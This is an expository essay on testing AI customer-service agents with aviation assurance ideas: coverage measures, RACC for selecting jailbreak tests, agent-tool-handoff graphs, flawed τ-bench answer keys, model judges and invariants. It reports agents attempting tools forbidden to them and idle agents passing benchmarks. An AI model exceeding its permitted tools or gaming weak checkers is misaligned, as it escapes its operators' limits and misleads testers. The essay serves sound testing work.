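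Companies rarely publish their test results, but *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) reports results for the software that controlled the orientation of HETE-2, a scientific satellite. Dupuy and Leveson first tested the roughly 6,000 lines of code against the specification, then measured coverage and added tests to reach MC/DC. The coverage work and the design of the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time.

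That work found important errors. The developers had changed the record of the satellite's solar paddles from a single yes-or-no value to four bits, one for each paddle, but parts of the program still compared the record with 1, so the program used the wrong inertia figures when all four paddles were open. The effect was too small to notice in the earlier simulations. An added test crashed the program because the code that handled bad magnetometer readings used a pointer that had never been set. The analysis also found a function that the program never called and a mode change that was missing from the specification.

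Testing revealed one fault only because MC/DC required a test of the second condition in a decision. Tests could have satisfied the weaker measures and missed it, though the fault would have done no damage. Decision coverage could have found the more serious paddle fault, but only because the decision containing it happened to use "or" instead of "and".

In this program, MC/DC was not much harder to achieve than decision coverage, since only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition. The programmers had kept decisions simple by nesting them, a style that Dupuy and Leveson consider error-prone. Their study, which they describe as "one data point", is good evidence that examining untested code is worth the effort, but weaker evidence that MC/DC is better than simpler measures. A language model has no useful counterpart to those simpler measures either.

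Testers can look for faults without MC/DC by trying more varied requests, hiring people to attack the system, or using neuron coverage to guide random changes to inputs. To decide when to stop testing, they can use the failure-rate calculation, which, unlike structural coverage, gives an upper limit for the failure rate on the mix of requests they sampled.

The check for unintended behaviour is much harder to replace. If the airline's model has learned to waive the fee for passengers named "TEST", and one request in a million comes from such a passenger, testers who sample requests at random need about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing the name at least once. In ordinary code, the coverage report would list a special case for that name as unexecuted after one run of the test suite. In the model, the same code and largely the same neurons process every name, so no part stands out as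 untested.

Even in ordinary code, coverage reveals only some unintended behaviour. The program with the missing brackets lets people skip the sign-in through code that the tests fully cover.

### Coverage of internal representations

Testers could look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to ideas people recognise, instead of counting individual neurons. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content it was trained to refuse.

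The method starts with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts from known categories. Software records the activity in the model's middle layers as the model reads each prompt, and principal component analysis finds the 64 directions in which that activity varies most. Every new prompt then gets a score for each direction. Six measures summarise a whole test suite, including the share of directions in which at least one prompt scores above a threshold and the share of pairs of directions that at least one prompt activates together.

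The RACC measures worked much better than neuron coverage on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. When Wei and colleagues added harmless prompts to a suite of harmful ones, neuron coverage rose by an average of 22% on one benchmark and 43% on another, while the RACC measures rose by 1% and 3%. When a suite of 100 prompts covered ten categories of harm instead of two, RACC rose by 52% and neuron coverage by 1%.

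They also used the measures to choose tests from a pool in which half the prompts were either harmless or reworded copies. On one benchmark, selecting half the pool with the best group of RACC measures captured 75% of the useful prompts. Selecting with neuron coverage captured 25%, while random selection would be expected to capture 50%. Harmless and reworded prompts activate neurons in new ways, so a tester who follows neuron coverage will tend to select them.

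RACC is therefore a good guide to which jailbreak tests to run first, but it gives no rule for when to stop testing. With the same threshold, a plain suite of harmful prompts activated 99% of the directions in one model but only 53% and 49% in the other two. Wei and colleagues chose the thresholds through preliminary experiments and also propose a way to set them from the calibration prompts. Even with a better threshold, a score of 100% would mean only that the tests had activated every direction found in the 100 calibration prompts.

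For the same reason, testers can't rely on RACC to reveal behaviour that nobody thought to include in the calibration set. When Wei and colleagues tested prompts from categories outside that set, the average score was 25% lower than for prompts from the calibrated categories. They reasonably take this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts. But a tester looking for unexpected behaviour has no examples to calibrate with, just as nobody would have known to include the passenger name "TEST" without already having found the problem.

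A method that filled this gap would have to derive its list of directions from the model, not from examples chosen by people. Engineers would need to know what each direction means, so that they could match it to a requirement or notice that none explains it. They would also need evidence that the list includes everything that affects the model's behaviour. Then an unexplained direction could serve the same purpose as an unexecuted line of code.

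Any such method also needs access to the model's internal activity, as do RACC and all the neuron measures. An airline that rents its model usually doesn't have this access. It can still measure coverage of the parts its own developers designed, such as tools, permissions and hand-offs between agents.

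## Coverage of the workflow around the model

Outside the model, testers can measure coverage of the orchestration code and of the developers' decisions about which agents exist and what each may do.

### Coverage of the orchestration code

The orchestration code is ordinary software, so standard coverage measures work on it. Testers can replace the model with a stand-in that returns a prepared answer, which makes each test repeatable and avoids the cost of running the model.

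Developers test the workflow around the model less than they could. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the existing tests of ten popular open-source agent systems, most of them for programming. They concentrated on code that depends on a model's output, such as code that reads a tool request or picks the next step. On average, the tests covered 44% of the lines in this code and 41% of the branches, which are the possible outcomes of its decisions. When the researchers planted small faults there, the tests caught an average of 34%. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran. For another 26%, tests ran the faulty code but still passed.

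Coverage was lowest for the decisions that coordinate the agents' work. In a sample of 700 decisions, tests produced every outcome for 38% of those that handle tool calls, but for only 14% of those that control orchestration. A tester can easily invent a tool call because it has a fixed format, whereas a decision about what happens next may depend on everything that has happened in the session. Developers can still test such code well. In Kimi Code, a programming agent whose developers built reusable stand-ins for the model, its server and its tools, tests covered 93% of the lines that depend on the model.

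Xiong and colleagues also built a system in which a model looks up what data each part of the code expects, then writes tests for uncovered code. It found 122 bugs in recent versions of the agent systems, 88 of them new. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new bugs when the paper appeared. One bug was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. It masks passwords and other secrets before it saves a session's history, but it missed any secret in a list inside another list. The system found only 43 of 250 older bugs, even though the researchers told it which functions or classes to test. The best competing tools found 2.

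### A graph of agents, tools and hand-offs

The same few lines of code may carry out every hand-off in a system, so a test can run them all without the triage agent ever passing a customer to the seat-booking agent. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore measure coverage of the layout that the developers declared. Their software loads the program, reads its definitions of agents, tools and hand-offs, and builds a graph

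G = (A, T, P, F, H)

Here A is the set of agents and T the set of tools. P contains each pair of an agent and a tool it may use, F each pair of an agent and a tool it may not use, and H each pair of agents where the first can hand over to the second. Every agent that a conversation can reach is an obligation, meaning something that the tests must show at least once. So is every permission, prohibition and hand-off involving those agents. Coverage is the share of obligations that at least one test has shown, and there are four criteria:

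- **Agents:** every reachable agent takes part in some run.
- **Allowed tools:** every agent calls each tool it may use.
- **Forbidden tools:** for every tool an agent may not use, some run records an attempt or a refusal.
- **Hand-offs:** control passes along every declared hand-off.

For the airline, these criteria give 3 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 13 obligations.

The coverage criterion for forbidden tools requires the agent to either attempt the call or refuse it, because most runs never test the prohibition. If a customer asks about luggage and the question-answering agent doesn't change a seat, the tester doesn't learn whether it would change one if the customer pressed it to.

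To create the tests, a language model writes a customer message for each obligation without naming the agent or tool. The software sends the message, checks which calls and hand-offs follow, and lets the model revise the message, for up to five attempts.

### Results on ten workflows

Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied this to ten workflows with 403 obligations in total. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, replaced the tools with stand-ins and ran each evaluation once. They counted a forbidden use only if the agent attempted it, so a low figure in that row is good.

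| Obligation | Observed in the airline workflow | Observed in all ten workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes part | 3 of 3 | Not reported (49 agents) |
| Agent uses an allowed tool | 2 of 2 | 45 of 65 |
| Agent attempts to use a forbidden tool | 0 of 4 | 23 of 248 |
| Agent hands over to another | 4 of 4 | 31 of 41 |

The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 for allowed tools and 36 of 48 for hand-offs, but only the table's totals add up to 403. The figure for the airline's agents follows from the airline's four hand-offs, which involve all three agents.

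In the four workflows where every tool was at most one hand-off from the start, the tests reached all seven allowed uses. They missed more allowed uses when a tool was two hand-offs away or when two specialists had similar jobs. In six workflows, an agent tried at least once to use a tool forbidden to it. For example, in a financial research system, a request for one complete answer that included verification could lead the planning agent to try the verifier's tools.

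The airline's score of 0 of 4 is slightly too favorable. One test was designed to make the seat-booking agent use the question look-up tool, but the triage agent tried to use it instead. The triage agent isn't allowed to use that tool either, but the score counts only attempts by the agent the test targeted. By the paper's own definition of coverage, the tests observed one of the four forbidden uses.

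The agents could make these attempts only because the test software gave them dummy versions of the forbidden tools. In AgentOps's published code, the triage agent has no tools. The 23 attempts therefore show how well instructions alone keep an agent to its job, but they don't show that anyone could have changed a seat improperly. A tester can check the actual barrier by sending the orchestration code a fake request for the seat-update tool that appears to come from the triage agent, and confirming that the code refuses it. This test needs no model, and its result is repeatable.

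The first of two further experiments on the airline workflow compared loose and strict routing prompts. Both of the permitted tool uses worked on the first attempt with either prompt, so the test was too easy to show a difference.

In the second experiment, the tools returned either an error or garbled data. The agents passed every test, but to pass they only had to call the tool, avoid a crash, give a substantial reply and not show the customer the raw error. An agent sometimes based a plausible answer on the garbled data and still passed.

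### When the model decides whether to take a path

An unobserved hand-off is harder to explain than an unexecuted line of code, because the model decides whether to hand off. The test messages may have been unsuitable, another agent may answer such requests itself, or the test software may be at fault. An investment workflow accounted for 11 of the 20 missed tool uses, and many of its supposed tools were hand-offs that the test software couldn't call.

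Five failed attempts to trigger a path are also weak evidence that the agent can't take it. If an agent made a hand-off on 45% of suitable messages, five independent attempts would all miss it about one time in twenty. The same calculation applies to forbidden tools, so an agent could call one on 45% of the messages that invite its use and still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no such call in five attempts.

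An observed hand-off can also be misleading. In one workflow, an assistant was supposed to hand over to a Spanish-speaking colleague if the user preferred Spanish. It did not hand over after any of the first three test messages, although in the third the user said they were more comfortable in Spanish. It handed over after the fourth, in which the user asked for someone who could help in Spanish. The coverage report counts this hand-off as covered, but a tester who read the third attempt would probably report a fault.

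Huo and colleagues argue that any measure of adequacy for agents must allow for this variation. One remedy is to set a minimum success rate for each obligation. If a hand-off must happen in at least 95% of the cases that require it, 59 successes in a row on varied messages would show this with 95% confidence. Repeating tests is practical for a small system, as the airline's tests took less than five minutes in total.

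### AgentAssay's five measures

AgentAssay, the framework that also gives statistical verdicts on repeated runs, measures coverage differently. Bhardwaj defines five measures, each between 0 and 1:

- **Tool coverage** is the share of available tools that the agent has called.
- **Path coverage** is the number of different sequences of actions and tool calls observed, divided by an estimate of how many exist.
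- **State coverage** is 1 − e^(−s/λ), where s is the number of different situations the agent has been in, grouped into broad types, and λ is the number the team expects.
- **Boundary coverage** is the share of extreme tool inputs tested, such as an empty list or the largest permitted number.
- **Model coverage** is the share of the intended language models that the team has tested.

The overall score is their geometric mean:

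C = (C_tool × C_path × C_state × C_boundary × C_model)^(1/5)

Some of these measures usefully supplement the graph. Boundary coverage encourages testers to try unusual inputs, and path coverage reflects the order of events, whereas the graph records only single steps. AgentAssay can also look for the weakest measure and generate tests to raise it.

Path coverage, however, can fall when a test finds a new path. AgentAssay can estimate the number of possible paths with a formula from ecology, d + f₁²/(2f₂), where d is the number of different paths observed, f₁ the number observed once and f₂ the number observed twice. Suppose testers have observed 20 paths, 8 of them once and 4 of them twice. The estimate is 28, so coverage is 20/28, or 71%. If the next run takes a new path, the estimate rises to about 31 and coverage drops to 67%.

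State coverage never reaches 100%, and it depends heavily on λ, the number of situations the team expected. A team that has observed 50 situations scores 63% if it expected 50, but 86% if it expected 25.

Combining the five measures into one score makes them less informative. Bhardwaj chose the geometric mean because a zero in one measure makes the whole score zero, but halving any one measure lowers the score by only 13%. The score also doesn't reflect the importance of what the tests missed. If an agent has ten tools and all five measures are 90%, the score is 90% whether the untested tool looks up opening hours or issues refunds. None of the measures covers forbidden tool uses, so a suite can get a high score without testing any prohibitions.

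AgentAssay uses the overall coverage score to decide whether to release a new version. If the tests pass but coverage is below a minimum, a person has to review the release. The method does not establish what minimum makes an agent safe. Bhardwaj states that higher coverage finds more faults and cites the paper's experiments as support, but the reported results include neither coverage scores nor faults found. Teams would do better to report the five measures separately, with a list of what the tests missed.

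### When to stop, and what remains hidden

MC/DC gives aviation engineers a rule for when to stop testing and helps them find code that does something nobody intended. The graph gives testers a similar rule for the declared workflow, which is to stop when they have observed every obligation. For this to work, a refusal by the code must count as covering a forbidden use. If only attempts count, as in the experiments, a workflow whose agents always obey cannot reach full coverage.

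The list of obligations is finite because developers declare every agent and tool in advance, but it can be long. One workflow with 12 agents and 12 tools had 167 obligations, 132 of which were forbidden tool uses.

Testers have no such list for the requests that might lead an agent to misuse a tool it is allowed to use. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) generated unsafe tool-use scenarios and measured how many got past safety rules derived from existing benchmarks. It concludes that more tests broaden coverage but cannot make it complete.

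The graph helps reveal unintended behaviour only if someone compares it with the requirements. Suppose a developer gives the triage agent the seat-update tool by mistake. The software reads permissions from the code, so it lists this as an allowed use, writes a test for it and may report it as covered. The mistake also removes the matching prohibition, because in all ten workflows the forbidden uses were the pairs that the code did not allow. A reviewer with the requirements could spot the extra permission immediately. But if the model has learned to waive the fee for passengers named "TEST", the reviewer would not see this in the list, because those bookings use the same agents, tools and hand-offs as any other.

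### A failure with every path covered

A single conversation can cover nine of the airline's 13 obligations. A customer asks how many bags she can bring, so the triage agent passes her to the question-answering agent, which looks up the answer. She then asks for seat 14C. The question-answering agent hands her back to the triage agent, which passes her to the seat-booking agent, and the seat-booking agent updates the seat. Finally she asks about wifi, and the seat-booking agent returns her to the triage agent, following its instructions for unrelated questions in the code that AgentOps published. The tester covers the remaining four obligations by sending the orchestration code four made-up requests for forbidden tools, all of which it rejects.

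The next customer follows the same route. He asks whether he can bring crutches, because his leg is in plaster, and then asks for a seat with more legroom. The seat-booking agent moves him to an emergency-exit row, where passengers must be able to help in an evacuation. Every agent used only its permitted tool, the seat exists and the booking is his. The seat is wrong because of his injury, which he mentioned to a different agent three hand-offs earlier. In aviation terms, the tests exercised the declared control coupling between the agents but only a tiny sample of the data coupling, because customers can write anything.

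The airline can prevent this failure by moving the decision into code. The seat-update tool could block exit-row seats until the passenger confirms on a form that he can help in an evacuation. The rule would then be a branch in the code, and testers could cover both outcomes. The handling of other conditions that customers mention would still depend on the model's judgement.

Developers can therefore adequately test the orchestration code and the declared workflow, and they should demand far more than the 44% line coverage that Xiong and colleagues found. For code that decides whether an agent may take a dangerous action, full branch coverage is a reasonable minimum, and MC/DC is practical because such checks are usually short. Testers should use the workflow graph to check that their tests cover every tool and hand-off, and repeat those tests enough times to estimate how often they fail.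 Full coverage of the workflow is no evidence that the agents usually make the right choice, so a safety claim also needs a failure rate measured on realistic requests.

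## Open-ended tasks without complete requirements

To measure a failure rate on realistic requests, testers have to know which requests are realistic and what counts as a failure. In requirements-based testing, engineers settle both in advance. They write a finite list of requirements, so that each can have its own tests, and state an operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. They also need a test oracle to decide whether each result is correct. Testers have trouble providing any of these for an agent whose job is to "help this customer".

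### The list of requirements

Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench, a benchmark released in 2024 by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer. The agent under test has tools for looking up, changing and cancelling bookings, and a written policy that serves as the list of requirements. The benchmark compares the final database with the one a correct run should produce, and sometimes checks the reply for required text.

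Cao (2026) audited the policies of a later version, τ²-bench, for points where a competent agent could justify more than one action (*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*). The airline policy had 15 and the retail policy had 2. For example, one airline clause lets the agent offer a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". It is unclear whether a customer who complains but wants to keep the booking qualifies. Other clauses forbid changes to basic economy flights but let any customer change cabin, which leaves open whether someone can upgrade first and then change the flight.

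Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on gaps like these. Three models attempted every task four times and succeeded in 37% of attempts at these seven and 51% at the others. GPT-5 had the largest drop, 32 percentage points, although it was the best model on the unaffected tasks. Cao takes this as a sign that the seven tasks were ambiguous rather than just hard, which is plausible, but seven tasks is a small sample. Each model's results also varied more from run to run on these tasks, so some of the inconsistency that testers blame on a model may come from its instructions.

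Cao found all 17 gaps by reading the policies, before looking at any run. Cao checked whether each clause covered the situation, dealt with edge cases and combined clearly with other clauses, and whether it relied on unstated assumptions. A developer can make the same checks before testing begins and close many gaps with one sentence each.

### The operational design domain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to show that their tests cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) of a machine-learned component. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that carmakers use "ODD" for the conditions of the whole vehicle, while EASA calls those the operational domain and uses "ODD" only for the learned component.

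*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) gives such a demonstration for VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The researchers divided the five parameters that describe the system's situation into bins: 100 for the difference in altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the time until the aircraft are closest, and 9 for the system's previous advice. They then reduced the number of combinations.

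| Step | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All combinations of bins | 55,296,000 |
| After dropping the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed | 192,000 |
| After removing encounters that cannot become dangerous | 76,416 |
| Covered by existing scenarios | 2,001 |

The last filter uses physics. The aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and the researchers count a vertical gap of 100 feet as a near-collision. If the other aircraft flies level and t seconds remain, the largest gap that still matters, in feet, is

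h = min(1500, 100 + 53.3t)

With ten seconds left, an encounter with a gap of more than about 633 feet cannot become a near-collision. The filter also removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart.

The existing scenarios supplied 1.97 million rows of data but covered only 2.6% of the remaining combinations. Nobody had designed them for coverage, and the method's main benefit is that it lists the 74,415 combinations still to test. But most of the reduction in combinations came from dropping two parameters, so full coverage would apply only to encounters with an aircraft in level flight and would not show whether the system reverses its own advice at a bad moment. Stefani and colleagues also point out that a single scenario covers a bin without showing that the system behaves correctly there.

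For the task "help this customer", some parameters are easy to find. Under τ-bench's policy, a customer may cancel a flight if they booked it within the last 24 hours, if the airline has cancelled it, if it is in business class, or if their insurance covers the reason. The first three conditions are recorded in a database, and each is either true or false, so there are eight combinations. Stefani and colleagues' method excludes purely categorical parameters like these, but testers can try all eight combinations.

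The fourth condition depends on the customer's reason for cancelling, which can be anything. A tester cannot divide reasons into bins the way an engineer divides altitudes. Two encounters in the same altitude bin differ by at most 30 feet and pose nearly the same problem, so a test of one can reasonably represent the other. "My mother is ill" and "my mother-in-law is ill" also look similar, but an insurer may cover only one of them. Physical laws also do little to limit what a customer might write, whereas they do limit which encounters are possible.

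Carmakers also face conditions they cannot list. The automotive standard ISO 21448 covers harm from a vehicle that is working as designed. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. Engineers can test known unsafe scenarios directly, but they have to search for unknown ones, for example through simulation and long road trials, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

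Giving an exit-row seat to the passenger with his leg in plaster was an unknown unsafe scenario for the airline. Once someone thinks of that case, the airline can write a requirement and a test for it. The airline can also use the Good-Turing formula to estimate how often new kinds of request will appear. If reviewers sort 10,000 real requests into kinds and 200 of those kinds appear exactly once, about 2% of future requests will be of a kind not yet seen. The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers sort, and it doesn't measure how many of the new kinds are dangerous.

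### The oracle

Testers may specify the wrong expected answer even for a request they have chosen themselves. When Rabanser and colleagues measured agents' reliability, they used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. According to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page describing the remaining tasks, the errors included wrong passenger details, ambiguous instructions, requests for past dates, and expected answers that broke the policy, such as cancelling a non-cancellable flight.

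In that audit, reported in *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) also found that 31 of the 50 customer instructions left out a necessary detail, for example by referring to "the credit card" when the customer had two. After they corrected the answers and added the missing details, GPT-5's score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) estimate that, because of such faults, scores had understated by nearly 50% the rate at which leading agents solve a task in all five of five attempts.

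One wrong number in an answer key can cause a correct response to be marked as a failure. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task in which a customer cancelled two bookings and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made the right changes and correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but it failed because the answer key required the text "1628".

Errors like this make an agent look worse than it is. For a safety claim, it is more dangerous when the oracle passes a bad run. If the right response is to refuse a request, the database should stay the same, so an agent that does nothing may pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a do-nothing agent scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. The problem persists in τ²-bench. *Veritas* (2026) identified 24 airline tasks on which the checker could not tell a correct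 run from an idle one. (The match with the number of faulty tasks is a coincidence.)

Auditors can also disagree about which answers are wrong. Cuadron and colleagues treat a certificate issued without a change or cancellation as an error in the answer key, but Cao considers both readings of that clause defensible. The count of 24 errors thus depends partly on how the auditors read the policy. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* has since adopted many outside corrections, but Cao found that they changed individual tasks and not the ambiguous clauses. In one revised task, a customer may upgrade from basic economy and then change the flight, while in another the agent must refuse to allow this.

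Many researchers have examined τ-bench over several years, but an airline that writes its own answer key doesn't get that scrutiny. It should have a second person check the key before relying on any failure rate computed from it.

### Language models as judges

When replies are too varied for an answer key, developers often ask another language model to grade them. This can work very well. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a model judge with a specific rubric for each task agreed with a human on 96% of 941 decisions, about as often as two runs of the judge agreed with each other.

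A judge can agree with human graders overall and still make the errors that matter most for safety, which are passing runs that the humans failed. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) compared four judges with human graders on 100 runs and found substantial agreement for all four. Of the 56 runs that the humans failed, the strictest judge passed 2 and another passed 10. Because 56 runs is a small sample, the strictest judge's true rate of passing failed runs could plausibly be as high as 12%.

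Some questions are also harder for judges than others. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested three judges on 200 runs by programming agents. The judges agreed strongly with people on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had read files it should not have. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, because this required tracking every action through a long log.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined a judge in commercial use that graded test conversations with an agent that took orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch, people reading the transcripts found nine recurring problems, and the automatic checks caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the checks caught none.

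The judge had detected many of the problems, writing 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts in a set of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had only three categories, so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". The check that decided whether a conversation passed did not use the scores and looked only for crashes and a few fixed conditions. These figures come from one company's system and mostly reflect faulty connections between its components. They also show what can go wrong when a requirement is missing, because the judge had no instruction to grade whether orders were confirmed correctly.

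When failures are rare, a judge's raw count can also be misleading. Suppose the airline's agent fails once in 1,000 requests, and a judge flags every failure but also flags 1% of correct runs. Out of 100,000 runs, it will flag 100 failures and 999 correct runs. The judge is still useful because people can review 1,099 runs, but its raw count would be about eleven times the true number of failures. Testers therefore need people to check a sample of both the flagged and the passed runs.

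### A task with written procedures

Emergency procedures in aviation give testers a much better oracle. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a simulated cockpit for two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the Piper PA-44-180, with rules based on each aircraft's pilot's operating handbook. The benchmark has 73 tasks, such as restarting an engine or dealing with an electrical fire, and 259 safety constraints, each traceable to a handbook clause.

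The model can read instruments and set controls, but it can't directly set facts such as whether the engine is running. The simulator changes those only after the model has taken the necessary steps. To succeed, the model must reach every goal without ever breaking a constraint, and undoing a dangerous action later does not cancel the violation. Any sequence of actions that meets these conditions counts. Before accepting a task, the researchers also confirmed that a reference solution would succeed and that a program that did nothing would score zero. The second check would have exposed τ-bench's problem with idle agents.

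Twelve models attempted each task three times. The best, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs and solved 53.4% of the tasks all three times. The weakest succeeded in 12.3% of runs. In two-thirds of the failed runs, the model achieved the critical goals, such as getting the engine running, but missed some other required step. Models often omitted a step they had carried out in another run of the same task. In one run, a model saw an active electrical fire warning, decided it was probably left over from a fire that was already out, and acted on that assumption.

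The models had to work without the text of the emergency procedures, so the scores do not measure how well they would do with the checklist a pilot would normally have. The verdicts are still unusually trustworthy, because a reader can trace each one to a clause the manufacturer wrote. They can be this precise because the task is narrow. A human pilot keeps flying the aircraft while the model handles switches and instruments, and the handbook has a procedure for every emergency in the test.

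### Invariants

Without an answer key, testers can still check invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every run whatever the customer asks. Invariants are particularly well suited to checking payments and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in τ-bench for all the models they tested, and Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that charged or refunded more than double the correct amount.

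Suppose the airline adds an agent with a refund tool. One invariant is that it never refunds more than the customer paid:

total refunds on a booking ≤ total payments on that booking

The word "total" is important because the agent may issue more than one refund. If a customer paid $300, the agent might refund $200 for a cancelled leg and later another $150 as an apology. Each refund is below the fare, but together they exceed it by $50. The test should read the total paid and the total refunded from the payment records, not from the agent's own report.

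Testers can apply this check to any conversation, including recorded ones and thousands randomly generated by a program. Software engineers call the random version property-based testing, and Huo and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for testing agents. The airline could add invariants for seats: no two passengers have the same seat, and everyone who had a seat before the conversation still has one afterwards. Once the agent is in service, the same checks can block bad actions.

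However, invariants miss many failures. The constraints in AeroCopilotBench are mostly invariants, and in 296 of the 2,628 runs the model broke at least one constraint. But 1,604 runs failed, so checking only the constraints would have caught 18% of the failures. The refund rule also misses failures, because an agent can satisfy it while giving a full refund on a nonrefundable ticket or never refunding anyone. Testers therefore need to combine invariants with tasks in which the agent has to act.

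### Metamorphic relations

Another way to test without an answer key is to compare runs with each other. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should affect the result predictably, then checks for that effect. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of replacing a word in a sentence with a synonym, which should not change whether a program classifies the sentence as positive or negative. For agents, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the final state of the system, such as a booked meeting, and ignores differences in the reply or the intermediate steps.

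For the airline, rewording a request must not change the refund. A tester sends "Please cancel QX7R2M and refund me", resets the database, and then sends "I'd like my money back for QX7R2M, please cancel it". If the agent refunds $250 the first time and $180 the second, at least one refund is wrong, whether the new wording or random variation caused the difference. The tester can detect the error without knowing which refund is wrong.

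Other relations predict a change. τ-bench's policy sets compensation for a delay at $50 per passenger, so adding a second passenger to an eligible booking should double the value of the certificate. By contrast, changing the order of fields in a tool's output should have no effect.

The tester has to be sure that the new wording means the same thing as the original. "I can't fly tomorrow" and "I'm too ill to fly tomorrow" seem close, but the second gives a reason that insurance may cover, so the correct refund could differ. A person should check the pairs, at least for the important cases.

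Rabanser and colleagues ran similar experiments. When they renamed parameters and changed the format of dates and data, most models did nearly as well as before. Rewording the instructions lowered performance more. But they compared overall success rates, which requires an answer key and can hide changes in individual results. A metamorphic test would show those changes because it compares results task by task.

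Metamorphic tests cannot detect an agent that is consistently wrong. If the agent refunds the full fare for every non-refundable ticket, the refunds will match for every pair of requests. But the tests can reveal faults in the requirements. When two versions of a request lead to different refunds, the tester may check the policy and find that it supports both.

### Narrowing the task

An engineer might reply that nobody should give an agent an open-ended job where safety matters. If the airline limits the agent to a few well-defined tasks, it can write the requirements and test them all.

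Cao's comparison of the two τ²-bench domains supports this. The retail policy also had gaps, but none affected a task, because the tools closed them. An order is either pending or delivered, and after the agent modifies a pending order, the tools reject further changes. The retail tools contain 32 checks on their input, and the airline tools contain 18. The airline policy also warns twice that the software does not check whether a customer is eligible. Because there are only two domains and the retail policy was simpler to begin with, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the tools. It still gives developers a reason to move rules into code.

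Narrowing an agent's tasks makes it less useful to customers. A shopper who remembers another change after modifying an order can't get it from this agent, however reasonable the request. An airline agent that only swaps free seats can't help a parent whose nervous child is sitting alone on a full flight, although a human agent might find a passenger willing to move. The airline has to pay staff to handle such requests or leave them unanswered. As the permitted tasks become simpler, the agent also loses its advantage over an ordinary web form.

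Narrowing the permitted actions doesn't narrow what customers write, either. The model still has to recognise which requests fall outside its job, and a dangerous request may look routine. For example, the passenger in plaster asked for a seat with more legroom, an ordinary request for a seat-booking agent.

For actions that could injure someone or cost a lot of money, the benefit usually outweighs this drawback. The airline can let the agent answer any question about luggage while tightly restricting refunds and exit-row seats.

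### Missing requirements and unwritable ones

How much narrowing can help depends on why a requirement is missing. Some requirements are missing only because nobody has settled them or written them down. The airline, for example, knows or can decide whether a customer must change a booking to receive a certificate. Once the airline adds the rule to its policy, testers can write a test case for each side of it, and developers can often put it in code. Audits like Cao's, reviews of real conversations and incident reports help find these gaps.

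Other requirements cannot be written precisely enough to cover every case in advance. A policy can include "Do what the customer meant," but no finite list of conditions determines what each customer meant. People can still judge individual conversations, and they often agree, so a tester can have them grade a random sample to estimate how often the agent misunderstands. This gives a failure rate for that mix of requests, but it does not show that the agent meets the requirement in every case, as testing each branch can for a rule in code.

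The premise of a bounded task therefore holds for the agent's actions but not for the requests people make. The airline can list the agent's tools and the database conditions that matter, and should test those as thoroughly as any other software. It cannot list every request, so it has to sample them and keep looking for unsafe kinds nobody has thought of. If misunderstanding a request could injure someone and no check in code would catch the mistake, a person should approve the action.

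## Partners and models that are unknown at test time

A failure rate measured on realistic requests applies only to the system that was tested, and the airline's system may change whenever a supplier updates the model or another company's agent connects to it. Aircraft makers avoid this problem through configuration control, which keeps the system in service identical to the one they tested.

### Stepwise acceptance of aircraft modules

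Aircraft used to have a separate computer for each function. In integrated modular avionics, several functions share one computing platform, and different companies may supply the platform and the applications that run on it. The standard DO-297, from 2005, lets engineers earn credit towards approval for these parts one at a time. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a draft circular on using the standard, describes four tasks:

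1. The platform supplier develops the shared resources, such as memory and processor time, and documents the conditions for using them.
2. Each application supplier states what its application needs and verifies that it keeps to those conditions.
3. The integrator verifies that all the applications together keep to the conditions, and that the platform gives each one the resources it asked for.
4. The aircraft maker installs the result and tests it with the rest of the aircraft.

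A system is "composable" if adding an application doesn't invalidate what engineers have already verified about the others, so they can avoid retesting every application on the complete system. Composability depends on partitioning, which stops one application from disturbing another's memory or processor time even when something is faulty. Maintaining that separation takes continuing work. Matthews and VanderLeest (2021) point out in *Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* that DO-297 predates the use of multicore processors in aircraft.

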